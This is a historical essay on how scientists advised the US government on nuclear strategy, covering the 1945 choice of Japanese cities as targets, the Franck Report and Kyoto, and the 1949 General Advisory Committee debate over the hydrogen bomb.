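# Scientists as advisers on nuclear strategy: the Cold War record and its lessons

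## How scientists came to advise on nuclear war

During the Cold War, scientists advised governments on how to fight a nuclear war as well as how to build the weapons. Physicists had helped pick the first targets in 1945. Mathematicians and economists later calculated how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, and a White House panel examined the military's plan for a full-scale war. Britain and the Soviet Union also had such advisers, but the American record is by far the most complete because the United States has declassified so many of its papers.

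### Why governments asked

During the Second World War, commanders began bringing in scientists to study military operations statistically. Some results went against custom. Large convoys, for instance, turned out to be safer than small ones. By the end of the war, according to an article in American Heritage, every unit of the US Army Air Forces had its own division of analysts, and scientists sat alongside the generals.

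The atomic bomb made physicists both useful and scarce. President Roosevelt and his circle had no idea how to exploit nuclear fission until physicists explained it to them, and after Hiroshima the armed services eagerly sought their help. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, argues that policymakers under President Truman nevertheless ignored them. This is too strong as a claim about advice in general, because Truman himself appointed a committee of scientists to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over making the bombs. The claim is fairer if it refers to access to the president, which scientists gained under Eisenhower after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957.

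Secrecy reduced the competition that scientists faced as advisers. In the mid-1950s Gerard Smith, who advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on atomic matters, found that Dulles doubted how much destruction large bombs would cause in the Soviet Union. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), Smith could not correct him on the spot because other people in the room lacked the clearance to hear the facts. If a secretary of state could be so badly informed, an outside critic had little chance of checking an insider's figures.

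No one had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Herman Kahn, one of the best-known civilian strategists, argued in 1965 that history therefore offered few useful analogies and that doctrine had to rest on "abstract and analytical considerations". On that view, a general's years of service counted for less, and a clever civilian with a model could compete. Ward Wilson (2013) quotes Kahn in *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* and disagrees with him. American bombers had attacked 68 Japanese cities in 1945 and destroyed, on average, half of each. The officers who drafted the first atomic war plans had just been through that war, and they did not expect atomic bombs alone to win the next one. So there was some relevant experience, but soldiers had most of it and the theorists had hardly any.

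### The channels of advice

Advisers mostly answered the questions that their sponsors put to them, so it matters whom each body served.

| Channel | Dates | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Los Alamos from 1943, Livermore from 1952 | The Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb programme), then the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Wartime committees | 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, and the Secretary of War |
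| Air Force scientific panels | From the mid-1940s | Air Force leaders |
| RAND, a research institute in California | Begun December 1945, independent from May 1948 | At first, the Air Force |
| General Advisory Committee (GAC) | From January 1947 | The Atomic Energy Commission |
| President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) | 1957 to 1973 | The president |
| JASON, a group of academic consultants | From about 1960 | The Defense Department, through its research agency |
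| Outside critics | From 1945 | Nobody; they addressed Congress and the public |

The GAC was influential but had a narrow view. Its nine members met for two or three days about every two months, and their only staff was a part-time secretary. They relied on the Commission for their information and, increasingly, for their agenda. When a problem needed a military judgement, they asked the Commission to obtain one, because they thought it improper to discuss the services' requirements with the services directly. By 1952 the members felt that these habits had often kept them at a distance from decisions that depended heavily on technical arguments.

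RAND was closer to its client. It started as a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. According to *RAND Corporation*, a short history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the motive was to keep scientists available for military planning after the war. RAND's *Our History* describes the early staff as mathematicians and engineers who wanted to develop a science of war.

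PSAC grew out of a committee that Truman set up in the Office of Defense Mobilization in April 1951 and, according to Rigden, never consulted. Eisenhower moved it to the White House in November 1957. Its eighteen members met for two days a month and supervised panels that included several hundred more scientists. Primack and von Hippel, in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), write that its main purpose was to give the president independent advice as a counterweight to the agencies' sometimes self-serving recommendations.

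Accounts differ on how independent these advisers were. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, argues that JASON, a group formed by about twenty atomic physicists in January 1960, is independent. The group picks its own members, takes only questions it can answer from scientific first principles, and stays away from policy. Around 2001 it gave up its contract with the Pentagon's research agency rather than admit three people the agency had chosen. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, is more critical of the Cold War advisers as a class. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he describes them as "very much attached" to weapons contractors and other institutions of the security state, and says they always argued for more weapons research.

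JASON's control over its membership does not really answer that charge. A group can choose its own members and still share its sponsor's sense of which problems are worth studying. But a sponsor's interest does not make a calculation wrong. Others can check an estimate of how many bombers would survive an attack, whoever paid for it, and Wilson's argument applies most to advice that nobody could check in this way.

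Some scientists served on several of these bodies. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician and a founder of game theory, worked on the plutonium bomb and served on the committee that chose targets in 1945. He later joined the GAC and led an Air Force panel on long-range missiles.

J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967), a theoretical physicist, directed Los Alamos during the war and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (GAC) from 1947 to 1952. Scientists and the public held him in high regard, but he had very little standing with Truman. When the two met in October 1945, Oppenheimer confessed his guilt over the bomb, and Truman told an aide afterwards that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in the office again.

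Edward Teller (1908–2003), another Hungarian-born physicist, had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war and helped found the laboratory at Livermore. After Sputnik, he told a television audience that the United States had lost a battle greater than Pearl Harbor.

### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable damage in return. *Strange Stability* (Benjamin Wilson, 2025) shows that the word came from criminology. Dulles still used it that way in 1954, when he compared American nuclear forces to a security system that deters burglars by catching and punishing those who break in. The threat has to be believable, and one could doubt that an American president would accept the loss of New York to punish the Soviet Union for seizing West Berlin.

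A government that wants to deter must decide what to threaten. *City targeting* means aiming at population and industry, as in a plan to destroy Moscow. *Counterforce targeting* means aiming at the enemy's military forces, above all the nuclear ones. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force's long-range bombers in the mid-1950s, favoured counterforce targeting. He thought that the public feared for its cities, whereas professional soldiers feared losing their means of attack. Burr summarises a speech in which LeMay called for an immediate strike on 954 targets such as bomber bases, command centres and weapons stores.

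A weapon's power and accuracy largely determine which of these it can do. *Yield* is the energy of the explosion, measured by the weight of TNT that would release as much. In April 1945, Groves estimated in a *Memorandum* to Secretary of War Stimson (1945) that the first bombs would yield 5,000 to 20,000 tons, or 5 to 20 kilotons. A megaton is a million tons. The radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb must be eight times as powerful to reach twice as far.

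Accuracy has its own measure, the *circular error probable* or CEP, which is the radius within which half the weapons aimed at a point will land. Under the usual assumption about how misses scatter, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is

1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

A Navy study of the 1950s, which Burr reproduces, proposed a first submarine missile with a yield of 0.4 megatons and a CEP of four miles. At Hiroshima, about 15 kilotons destroyed buildings up to some 7,000 feet away. By the cube-root rule, 0.4 megatons would do the same out to about four miles, so half the missiles aimed at a city centre would wreck it. Against a concrete shelter that fails only if the missile lands within half a mile, the chance of success drops to about one in a hundred. This inaccuracy made the missile a weapon for use against cities, and the study listed Moscow and other centres of population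 or industry among its targets.

The Navy wanted the submarine for a different reason: an enemy could not easily find it. A *second-strike force* is a nuclear force that can survive an enemy's first blow and still retaliate. If a country keeps ten bombers at each of ten airfields and a surprise attack destroys nine of the airfields, ten bombers remain, and a careful enemy will judge the threat of retaliation by those ten. In his introduction to *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an article by the RAND analyst Wohlstetter, the magazine editor John Loosbrock told readers to judge deterrence by "what we would have left".

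When two countries' nuclear forces might not survive an attack, each is tempted to strike first. A country starts a *preventive war* because it expects its enemy to be stronger later, as when a country with several hundred bombs attacks a rival that has twenty and is building more. It makes a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes an enemy attack is imminent, as when radar operators report approaching bombers and the government launches its own before they arrive. The operators may be wrong, and Wilson gives a stray radar blip as an example of how a war could start by mistake. The standard argument for submarines and hardened silos is that a government that knows it can retaliate later has less reason to act on the blip.

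### Technical questions and strategic questions

How far a bomb's blast reaches is a technical question, because people who disagree about the answer can, at least in principle, settle it by measurement, for example at Hiroshima. Whether a given force will deter is a strategic question that depends on what other people intend and value, and on what the side making the threat is willing to risk.

The early arguments about deterrence were strategic in this sense. William Borden, a law student who later worked for the congressional committee on atomic energy, argued in 1946 that fear of punishment does not stop ordinary murderers and would not stop a dictator. Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought in 1953 that hundreds or a few thousand bombs might well be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and that hundreds of thousands would add little. The two men could have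 agreed on every fact about the bomb and still disagreed about whether fear of punishment would deter Stalin. Wilson points out that criminologists had long disagreed in much the same way about whether criminals weigh costs and benefits.

In practice the two sorts of question are seldom separate. In September 1945 planners for the Army Air Forces calculated how many atomic bombs the United States should hold. Their study, the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945), starts from a list of 66 Soviet cities that made 95 per cent of the country's aircraft and 97 per cent of its tanks. The planners assumed that one bomb would destroy four square miles, sorted the cities by size, allowed at most six bombs for the largest, and arrived at 204. They added ten bombs for enemy bases and ten for cutting off battlefields, for a total of 224.

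The planners assumed that the enemy would stop 35 per cent of the bombs on the way and that 75 per cent of the rest would fall close enough to the aim point. Since 0.65 × 0.75 is about 0.48, they divided 224 by 0.48 and reported a requirement of 466 bombs. A smaller programme against fifteen priority cities would require 123.

Some of these figures are firmer than others. The blast area came from photographs of Hiroshima, but the loss rate was a guess, set somewhat above the worst that one American air force had suffered on a single mission over Germany. One of the study's opening assumptions is that the main objective is the immediate destruction of the enemy's "will and capacity to resist". The tank and aircraft figures have some bearing on capacity, but no number in the calculation measures will. The planners gave no argument that destroying Soviet cities would break Soviet resistance,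 and the rest of their calculation was division.

Groves replied that the total was excessive. He thought the planners should at least double the blast area they assumed for each bomb, which would roughly halve the number needed for the cities, and that a city could be made useless without being totally destroyed. These corrections were reasonable, but they concerned how much area had to be destroyed, not whether destroying cities would break the enemy's will.

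In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a panel of officers to appraise a planned attack with 133 bombs, ten more than the smaller programme of 1945 had called for. They were also to assess its psychological effect on the Soviet will to fight, the question missing in 1945. According to Burr, the panel's *Harmon Report* concluded that Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, and that even a perfectly executed attack would not by itself "bring about capitulation". The officers still favoured using the bomb early. They had no way to measure will either, but they presented their conclusion about it as a judgement, which readers could dispute.

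Officers wrote the 1945 study, so scientists were not alone in this kind of slide, but they had particular trouble avoiding it. The GAC found that it could not give sensible technical advice without some idea of what the weapons were for, so it sometimes spoke on military policy as well. Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and a fourth physicist had met the same difficulty before the atomic bomb was used. In their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. In the paragraph before, they had advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war, which was a prediction about the Japanese government.

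## Choosing cities as targets in 1945

Discussion of targets began two years before the four physicists wrote that report. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the Manhattan Project, considered where to use the first bomb. Two of the five men present, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, were scientists who ran wartime research for the government. According to the committee's *Minutes of Meetings*, the general view favoured a "Japanese fleet concentration in the Harbor of Truk", a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo. Someone objected that the bomb should land in water too deep for easy salvage, in case it failed to explode. The committee preferred Japan to Germany for a similar reason, as it thought the Germans were more likely to learn from the weapon.

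The first choice was a military target, but concern for civilians does not appear among the reasons. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had raised that concern in March 1940, as Malloy (2007) recounts in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*. They expected wind-borne radioactivity to kill large numbers of civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They suggested using it as a depth charge near a naval base instead.

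### How the target moved ashore

Malloy argues that a series of engineering decisions at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944 made the bomb a weapon for use against cities, while senior officials in Washington paid little attention to targets.

The laboratory first considered ships as targets. In the autumn of 1943 Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and John von Neumann calculated that the blast from a bomb exploded in the air above a fleet would be "of negligible usefulness against ships", although its radiation would kill within two-thirds of a mile. An underwater explosion looked better because it might damage ships up to two miles away. In a shallow harbour, however, the range was perhaps only 300 yards, which would reduce the area of damage to less than a hundredth.

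Captain William Parsons, a naval officer, ran the division that had to turn the physics into a usable weapon. By November 1943 his staff had five designs, some for use underwater, and were seriously considering a bomb that would fit inside a torpedo. Oppenheimer thought five were too many and proposed in December to postpone the underwater work. Parsons resisted at first but agreed early in 1944. The two men apparently did not consult anyone senior in Washington.

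That left a bomb that would explode in the air. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the only delivery method under consideration was dropping it from about 30,000 feet. He wanted a burst height that would damage the largest number of "dwellings and factories" beyond repair. Such a burst spreads its blast widely, so it wrecks light buildings but does much less damage to bunkers or warships. The bomber had to fly high to escape the explosion, and from that height a crew could not reliably hit a small target. The Air Force usually made up for poor accuracy by sending more aircraft, but Los Alamos would have only a few bombs. Japanese cities were full of light buildings and large enough that a bomb could miss its aim point and still destroy a great deal.

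The physicists were too doubtful about underwater bursts. In February 1945 William Penney, a British specialist in blast, still thought the case for using the bomb against large warships was weak. An underwater test in 1946 showed that the bomb was highly effective against them, even in shallow water. The underwater design was abandoned partly because of these doubts, but also because an air-burst bomb was the quickest to build and Washington wanted a bomb soon.

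Some people at Los Alamos wanted no attack at all. In May 1944 Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies, asked him whether the first bomb might do most good as a demonstration in more or less uninhabited country. Parsons wrote to Groves that September about "tender souls" and warned that a test in the desert would be a "political and military fizzle". He thought it would lack the obvious destruction of people and buildings that would follow an explosion a thousand feet above Times Square. Oppenheimer agreed with him. Parsons had seen the aftermath of an accidental munitions explosion at Port Chicago in California, and could reasonably say that a crater in the desert would look disappointing. But predicting how a foreign government would respond went beyond engineering, and he had no special knowledge of that.

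### The Target Committee

In April 1945 the Manhattan Project and the Army Air Forces formed a joint Target Committee. It held its second meeting in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May, and Oppenheimer presented the agenda. The minutes of the Target Committee (1945) list eight scientists each day, along with four officers on the first day and three on the second. Parsons, Penney, Ramsey and von Neumann attended both days.

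The first item was how high the bomb should explode. Much of the blast misses the target if a bomb explodes too high, and much of it goes into the ground if it explodes too low. The best height depends on the yield, which nobody knew. In a December memorandum, *Height of Burst of the Gadget*, Penney (1944) had warned that the right height might be as low as 500 feet, when an earlier estimate had been at least 1,500. Part of the gap arose because Penney assumed a yield of 1,000 tons, while the colleague who made the earlier estimate had assumed 10,000. The best height scales with the cube root of the yield, so a tenfold difference in yield changes the height by a factor of about 2.15.

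The committee dealt with this uncertainty by comparing the effects of exploding the bomb too low and too high. A bomb that exploded 40 per cent below the best height would damage a quarter less area, as would one that exploded only 14 per cent above it. It was therefore safer to aim for a lower height.

For the uranium bomb, the committee put the best height of detonation at 1,550 feet if the yield was 5,000 tons and 2,400 feet if it was 15,000. If the crew set the fuse for 5,000 tons and the bomb yielded 15,000, it would explode about 35 per cent too low, and the area of damage would shrink by less than a quarter. If the crew set the fuse for 15,000 tons and the bomb yielded 5,000, it would explode 55 per cent too high, and the area would shrink by much more than a quarter. The committee therefore chose the setting for 5,000 tons and asked for other fuses in case better information arrived.

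This was good technical advice. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons. *The Height of the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) gives the height of the explosion as about 600 metres (1,970 feet), which is 18 per cent below the committee's best height for that yield and well within its margin. The estimates for the plutonium bomb were much worse. The committee prepared for 700, 2,000 or 5,000 tons, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki yielded about 21,000.

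The best height for the explosion, however, depends on the kind of building the bomb is meant to destroy. The committee's figures were for a pressure of five pounds per square inch, which is enough to destroy a lightly built house. Penney had calculated that a bomb meant for the wooden districts of Tokyo could explode twice as high as one meant for the concrete business quarter. So the committee had already assumed that the bomb was meant to destroy houses when it compared the two errors.

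Robert Stearns, a scientist working with the Air Forces, presented the possible targets. He had looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that blast could damage effectively and that were unlikely to be attacked before August. Groves later explained the last condition by saying that an undamaged city would let them assess the bomb's effects accurately. Stearns had five places that the Air Forces were willing to leave alone, and those present recommended the first four.

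| Target | Class | Points in its favour | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people; industry moving in from bombed cities; an "intellectual center" | None given |
| Hiroshima | AA | Army depot and port; a size that one bomb could largely destroy; hills that might focus the blast | Rivers, which made it a poor target for incendiary bombs |
| Yokohama | A | Untouched industry; far enough from the others to serve as a bad-weather alternative | Water between the main target areas; Japan's heaviest anti-aircraft defences |
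| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, with city buildings around it | None given |
| Niigata | B | A port of growing importance; oil refineries and machine tools | None given |

The remark about rivers misled. Wellerstein writes that a massive firestorm followed the explosion at Hiroshima and that fire caused most of the deaths.

Under the heading "psychological factors", the committee agreed that the bomb should have the greatest psychological effect on Japan and that its first use should be spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. It thought Kyoto served both aims because its people were "more highly intelligent and hence better able to appreciate the significance" of the bomb. The minutes contain no evidence for this claim, and the attendance list includes no specialist on Japan. Even if the claim were true, people in Kyoto who understood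 the bomb could not necessarily have made the government in Tokyo surrender.

The committee declined to recommend the Emperor's palace as a target and held that any such proposal should come from "authorities on military policy". The members evidently recognised that some targets raised questions outside their competence, but they did not treat a city of a million people as one of those targets.

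The minutes show that von Neumann attended on both days, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) adds that he worked on computations while Penney estimated damage and the distance at which people would die. The minutes record no opinion from him on any city. They present the ranking as the recommendation of "those present", so he presumably accepted it, but the idea that he argued for Kyoto in particular is an inference.

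Historians disagree about how much the psychological factors mattered. In MPR News' *Why did the U.S. choose Hiroshima?* (2015), Wellerstein explains that the committee considered less deadly options, including a remote military installation and Tokyo Bay, but rejected them because they would not show the world how different the bomb was. Malloy thinks the bomb's technical limits had already required a city as the target, and that psychology only helped decide which one. The minutes support him on military targets, since they record that any small, strictly military objective had to lie within a much larger area open to blast damage, so that a miss would not waste the bomb. But Parsons had made the argument about spectacle in 1944, while his division was still designing the bomb, so it is hard to separate the two motives as cleanly as Malloy does.

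The committee met for the last time on 28 May and settled on Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The war plants in these cities were small and scattered around the edges. The members decided to ignore them and aim the first bomb at the centre of the chosen city.

### The Scientific Panel and the Franck Report

Neither Stimson nor General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, knew of this plan when they discussed targets on 29 May. Stimson had told Truman two weeks earlier that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to new weapons. Marshall wanted to begin with a purely military objective, such as a large naval installation. If that failed, he suggested, the United States could name several manufacturing centres and warn the inhabitants to leave.

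The question went to the Interim Committee, a group of senior civilians under Stimson that advised on atomic policy. The physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence made up its Scientific Panel. When the committee met on 31 May, Lawrence raised the idea of a demonstration. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the others feared that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would sacrifice the shock of surprise. Oppenheimer and Groves held that only an attack on real buildings would demonstrate anything.

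Stimson insisted that the target could not be a civilian area, but he also wanted the bomb to impress as many inhabitants as possible. Conant proposed targeting a vital war plant that employed many workers and was "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. This sounded like a compromise with Marshall, who had left before the afternoon discussion. But three days earlier the Target Committee had decided to ignore the plants and aim for the city centre. Malloy finds no evidence that Groves corrected Stimson or Conant.

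Compton reported the outcome on 2 June to scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, who formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck. The Franck Report argued that only international control of atomic energy could stop an arms race, and warned that attacking Japan without first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place would make such a race certain.

The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June, in a text reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. The physicists acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and recognised an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives.

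The panel members were right to disclaim special competence in political and military problems. Their recommendation required that competence because it depended on their prediction that no demonstration would end the war. They could use physics to estimate how bright a demonstration would be and how likely the bomb was to fail, but not to predict what the Japanese cabinet would do after seeing one. Their short text gives no reasons for the prediction, so Stimson could not judge how much confidence it deserved. The panel was also less united than it sounded, since Lawrence apparently kept arguing for a demonstration in its later meetings.

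The Franck committee was making a political forecast too. An arms race did follow, but this does not show that a demonstration would have prevented it, because the Soviet Union might have wanted its own bomb anyway. The Chicago scientists' advantage was that they looked beyond the end of the war. The panel also gave the postwar period some thought, and recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting their suggestions on cooperation.

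On 21 June the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a military installation or war plant next to houses. It had accepted the part of the panel's advice that matched its own view of three weeks earlier. The panel had also advised telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but at Potsdam in July Truman only hinted to Stalin that it existed. Compton later recalled that using the bomb had seemed a foregone conclusion from the start. Groves thought the Interim Committee existed less to give advice than to show the public that the War Department had not decided alone.

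The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of the Franck committee, tried once more in July by circulating a petition that asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender in detail and refused them. The petition had no effect, and the strike order went out on 25 July.

### Kyoto, and what Truman understood

Stimson overruled the advisers on one city, Kyoto. On 30 May he summoned Groves, asked about the targets and, as Groves remembered it, told him at once, "I don't want Kyoto bombed." He spoke of its history as the former capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Groves kept trying, and on 21 July, while Stimson was at Potsdam, an aide cabled on Groves's behalf to ask for Kyoto as the first choice. Stimson refused again, and Nagasaki was then added to the target list.

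By this time Stimson also had a strategic argument against bombing Kyoto. He told Truman on 24 July that such a "wanton act" could leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against Russia in the decades after the war. The Target Committee had also reasoned about what people in Japan would think, but it had considered only the days after the explosion and had concluded that Kyoto was a good target.

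Truman agreed, and wrote in his journal the next day that the target would be "a purely military one", soldiers and sailors and "not women and children". In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein bases a book-length argument on this entry. He thinks Truman meant what he wrote. On this reading, Truman understood the decision to spare Kyoto as a choice between a civilian target and a military one, and learned that Hiroshima was a city only after it was destroyed.

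Most of the other evidence concerns what Truman did not hear. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* notes that Stimson's records of his briefings do not show that he told Truman civilians would die, and that a sample announcement shown to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he has found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the strike order. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he disliked killing "all those kids".

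Wellerstein acknowledges in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents* that most scholars read the journal differently. Malloy takes it as self-deception, encouraged by target reports at Potsdam that stressed each city's military industry. An earlier conversation is also evidence against a complete misunderstanding. On 6 June Stimson told Truman he feared the Air Force would leave Japan so bombed out that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson could hardly have meant anything but intact cities, although a president new to the subject may not have thought it through. Still, there is no record of anyone telling Truman that the planners meant to hit the centre of a city and ignore its factories.

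At Hiroshima, the crew aimed at a bridge in the middle of the city because they could recognise its shape from the air. The bomb fell where the planners wanted it, killing about 80,000 people at once and leaving the main war plants, on the outskirts, largely untouched. At Nagasaki, the aim point was also in a residential district, but cloud hid it, and the bomb fell several miles away between two large war plants. This was closer to the kind of target Stimson had approved than the centre of Hiroshima was. Immediate deaths were about half those at Hiroshima.

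It is unclear whether Japan's surrender on 14 August proved the advisers right about the shock, because the Soviet Union had entered the war on 9 August and a blockade had already cut Japan off. Historians still dispute how much the bombs, the Soviet entry and the blockade each contributed, and *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) lists the question among many that remain open. They also dispute the motive for the bombing, which the British physicist Patrick Blackett called the first major operation of a diplomatic war with Russia.

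### Weapon design and the precedent of city bombing

Many historians see no need for Malloy's bomb-design explanation. American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 and killed perhaps 100,000 people. J. Samuel Walker, summing up the usual view, called the atomic attacks "a logical extension" of the reasoning behind conventional terror bombing. Michael Sherry and Tami Davis Biddle likewise argue that American leaders had accepted the killing of civilians well before Hiroshima.

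Malloy replies that deliberate attacks on whole urban areas cannot have caused the bomb's design, because the American air forces turned to them only in late 1944 and early 1945, and Parsons had already described a bomb for destroying dwellings and factories in May 1944. Malloy also points out that Stimson, Marshall and Truman were still uneasy about attacking cities in the summer of 1945, which is odd if the question had been settled.

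The dates help him less if other countries are included. The CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes German and British bombers attacking cities before 1943, and the scientists at Los Alamos knew about these attacks. Penney drew on that experience when he advised aiming to destroy houses completely, partly because Londoners had quickly repaired houses that flying bombs had only damaged, and partly because heavy casualties would hamper the firefighters. When a general proposed Tokyo as a target in May 1943, the recorded objection was that the bomb might be salvaged if it failed to explode.

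The naval target might have disappeared anyway. According to We Are The Mighty's *Truk Atoll, Japan's own Pearl Harbor, was the original target*, the Japanese fleet had left Truk by February 1944, only weeks after Parsons gave up the underwater bomb. Even if the atomic torpedo had been finished, there would have been few fleets left to sink by August 1945.

Malloy's narrower claim, that the bomb's design had made some options impractical by the summer of 1945, is better supported. Marshall could ask for an attack on a naval installation, but Los Alamos had no bomb designed to sink ships and no time to build one. Malloy accepts that the fire raids made it easier for the Interim Committee to approve the remaining options.

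The bomb's design did not force anyone to aim at the middle of a city. The Target Committee had noted in May that the high pressure directly beneath a well-placed bomb could destroy the solid buildings of the Kokura Arsenal, and Marshall preferred Kokura in June. On 9 August Kokura was the primary target for the second bomb, with the aim point inside the arsenal, and the crew went on to Nagasaki only because smoke hid the arsenal.

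## The decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In June 1945, the four physicists on the Scientific Panel told Stimson that they saw no alternative to using the atomic bomb. They also recommended work on a far bigger one. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and they thought it might release a thousand times as much energy as a fission bomb. By late September they had turned against it. Compton wrote for the panel that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with such a weapon. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that many of the scientists in the later dispute changed sides at least once. Fermi did so four times, if his work on the bomb after 1950 counts as a change.

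### What the Soviet test changed

Hardly anyone worked on the Super in the late 1940s. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months or so on it from 1947 to 1949. In August 1949 Teller himself put it last on a list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos.

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. American scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build one. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American test, as the physicist Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). But most officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and even Los Alamos had been planning on a Soviet bomb in 1952.

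After the Soviet test, Americans could imagine the Soviet Union building the Super first, but the weapon was no easier to build than before. Physicists knew that fusing deuterium would release energy, but not whether a fission bomb could ignite it and keep it burning. They expected to need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, and reactors that made tritium could not make plutonium at the same time. If ignition worked, designers could make the explosion as large as they wanted by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

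### The GAC report of 30 October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission called the GAC to a special meeting at the end of October. The commissioners asked how much talent and material the Super would require, but also whether the United States would use one if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. The officers who met the committee could not settle the military questions. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the weapon's main value would be psychological.

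Eight of the nine members attended the meeting. A week earlier Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he feared that the country would come to rely on it. Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds from the start, and several colleagues later credited him with leading the opposition. Fermi and Rabi leaned towards going ahead on Saturday but had turned against it by Sunday. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

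In Part I of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) called for greater production of fissionable material and an "intensification of efforts" to make atomic weapons for tactical purposes, such as use on a battlefield. It also strongly favoured the booster, a fission bomb made more efficient by a small amount of fusion fuel. The Super was the only nuclear weapon it opposed.

Part II deals with the Super as a technical project. The members believed that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They warned that no one could determine from theory whether a design would work, and that many full tests might be necessary. They expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, which would devastate hundreds of square miles. They could not tell whether it would be cheaper than fission bombs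 per square mile destroyed. Smaller versions were possible, but there appeared to be "no chance" that these would be an economical alternative to fission bombs.

In Part III the members agreed that an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb would be wrong "at the present moment" and asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon, so they attached two signed annexes.

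Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never producing the Super, which they wrote "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that the country could set an example of limits on total war by giving it up. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would very probably detect the test.

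### Technical, strategic and moral claims

The GAC separated its opinions from its technical account more clearly than the Scientific Panel had in 1945. Oppenheimer's covering letter describes the annexes as attached to the report "but not a part of it". In the technical part, the members openly state what they did not know. They also judge that the weapon had a good chance of being developed, although they hoped it would never exist. This is hard to reconcile with the later suspicion that they had exaggerated the difficulties.

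Their figures for damage followed the cube-root rule for blast, by which a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. In December one member, the physicist Lee DuBridge, argued that no realistic target was large enough to fill the area a Super could destroy, so about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. A Super would need the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced material for four more. It would therefore do the damage of thirty atomic bombs with the resources for eight. After allowing for extra time and effort, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be two to three times more efficient for a given area of destruction, a modest advantage for such an uncertain project.

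The strategic claims were less well supported. The majority asserted that if the Soviet Union used a Super, reprisals with America's "large stock of atomic bombs" would be comparably effective. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*, the United States reportedly had about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and expected some 400 by late 1951. That many bombs could do terrible damage, but whether they would deter Stalin was a matter of judgement about him. The majority also predicted that owning the Super would turn world opinion against the United States, but offered no evidence.

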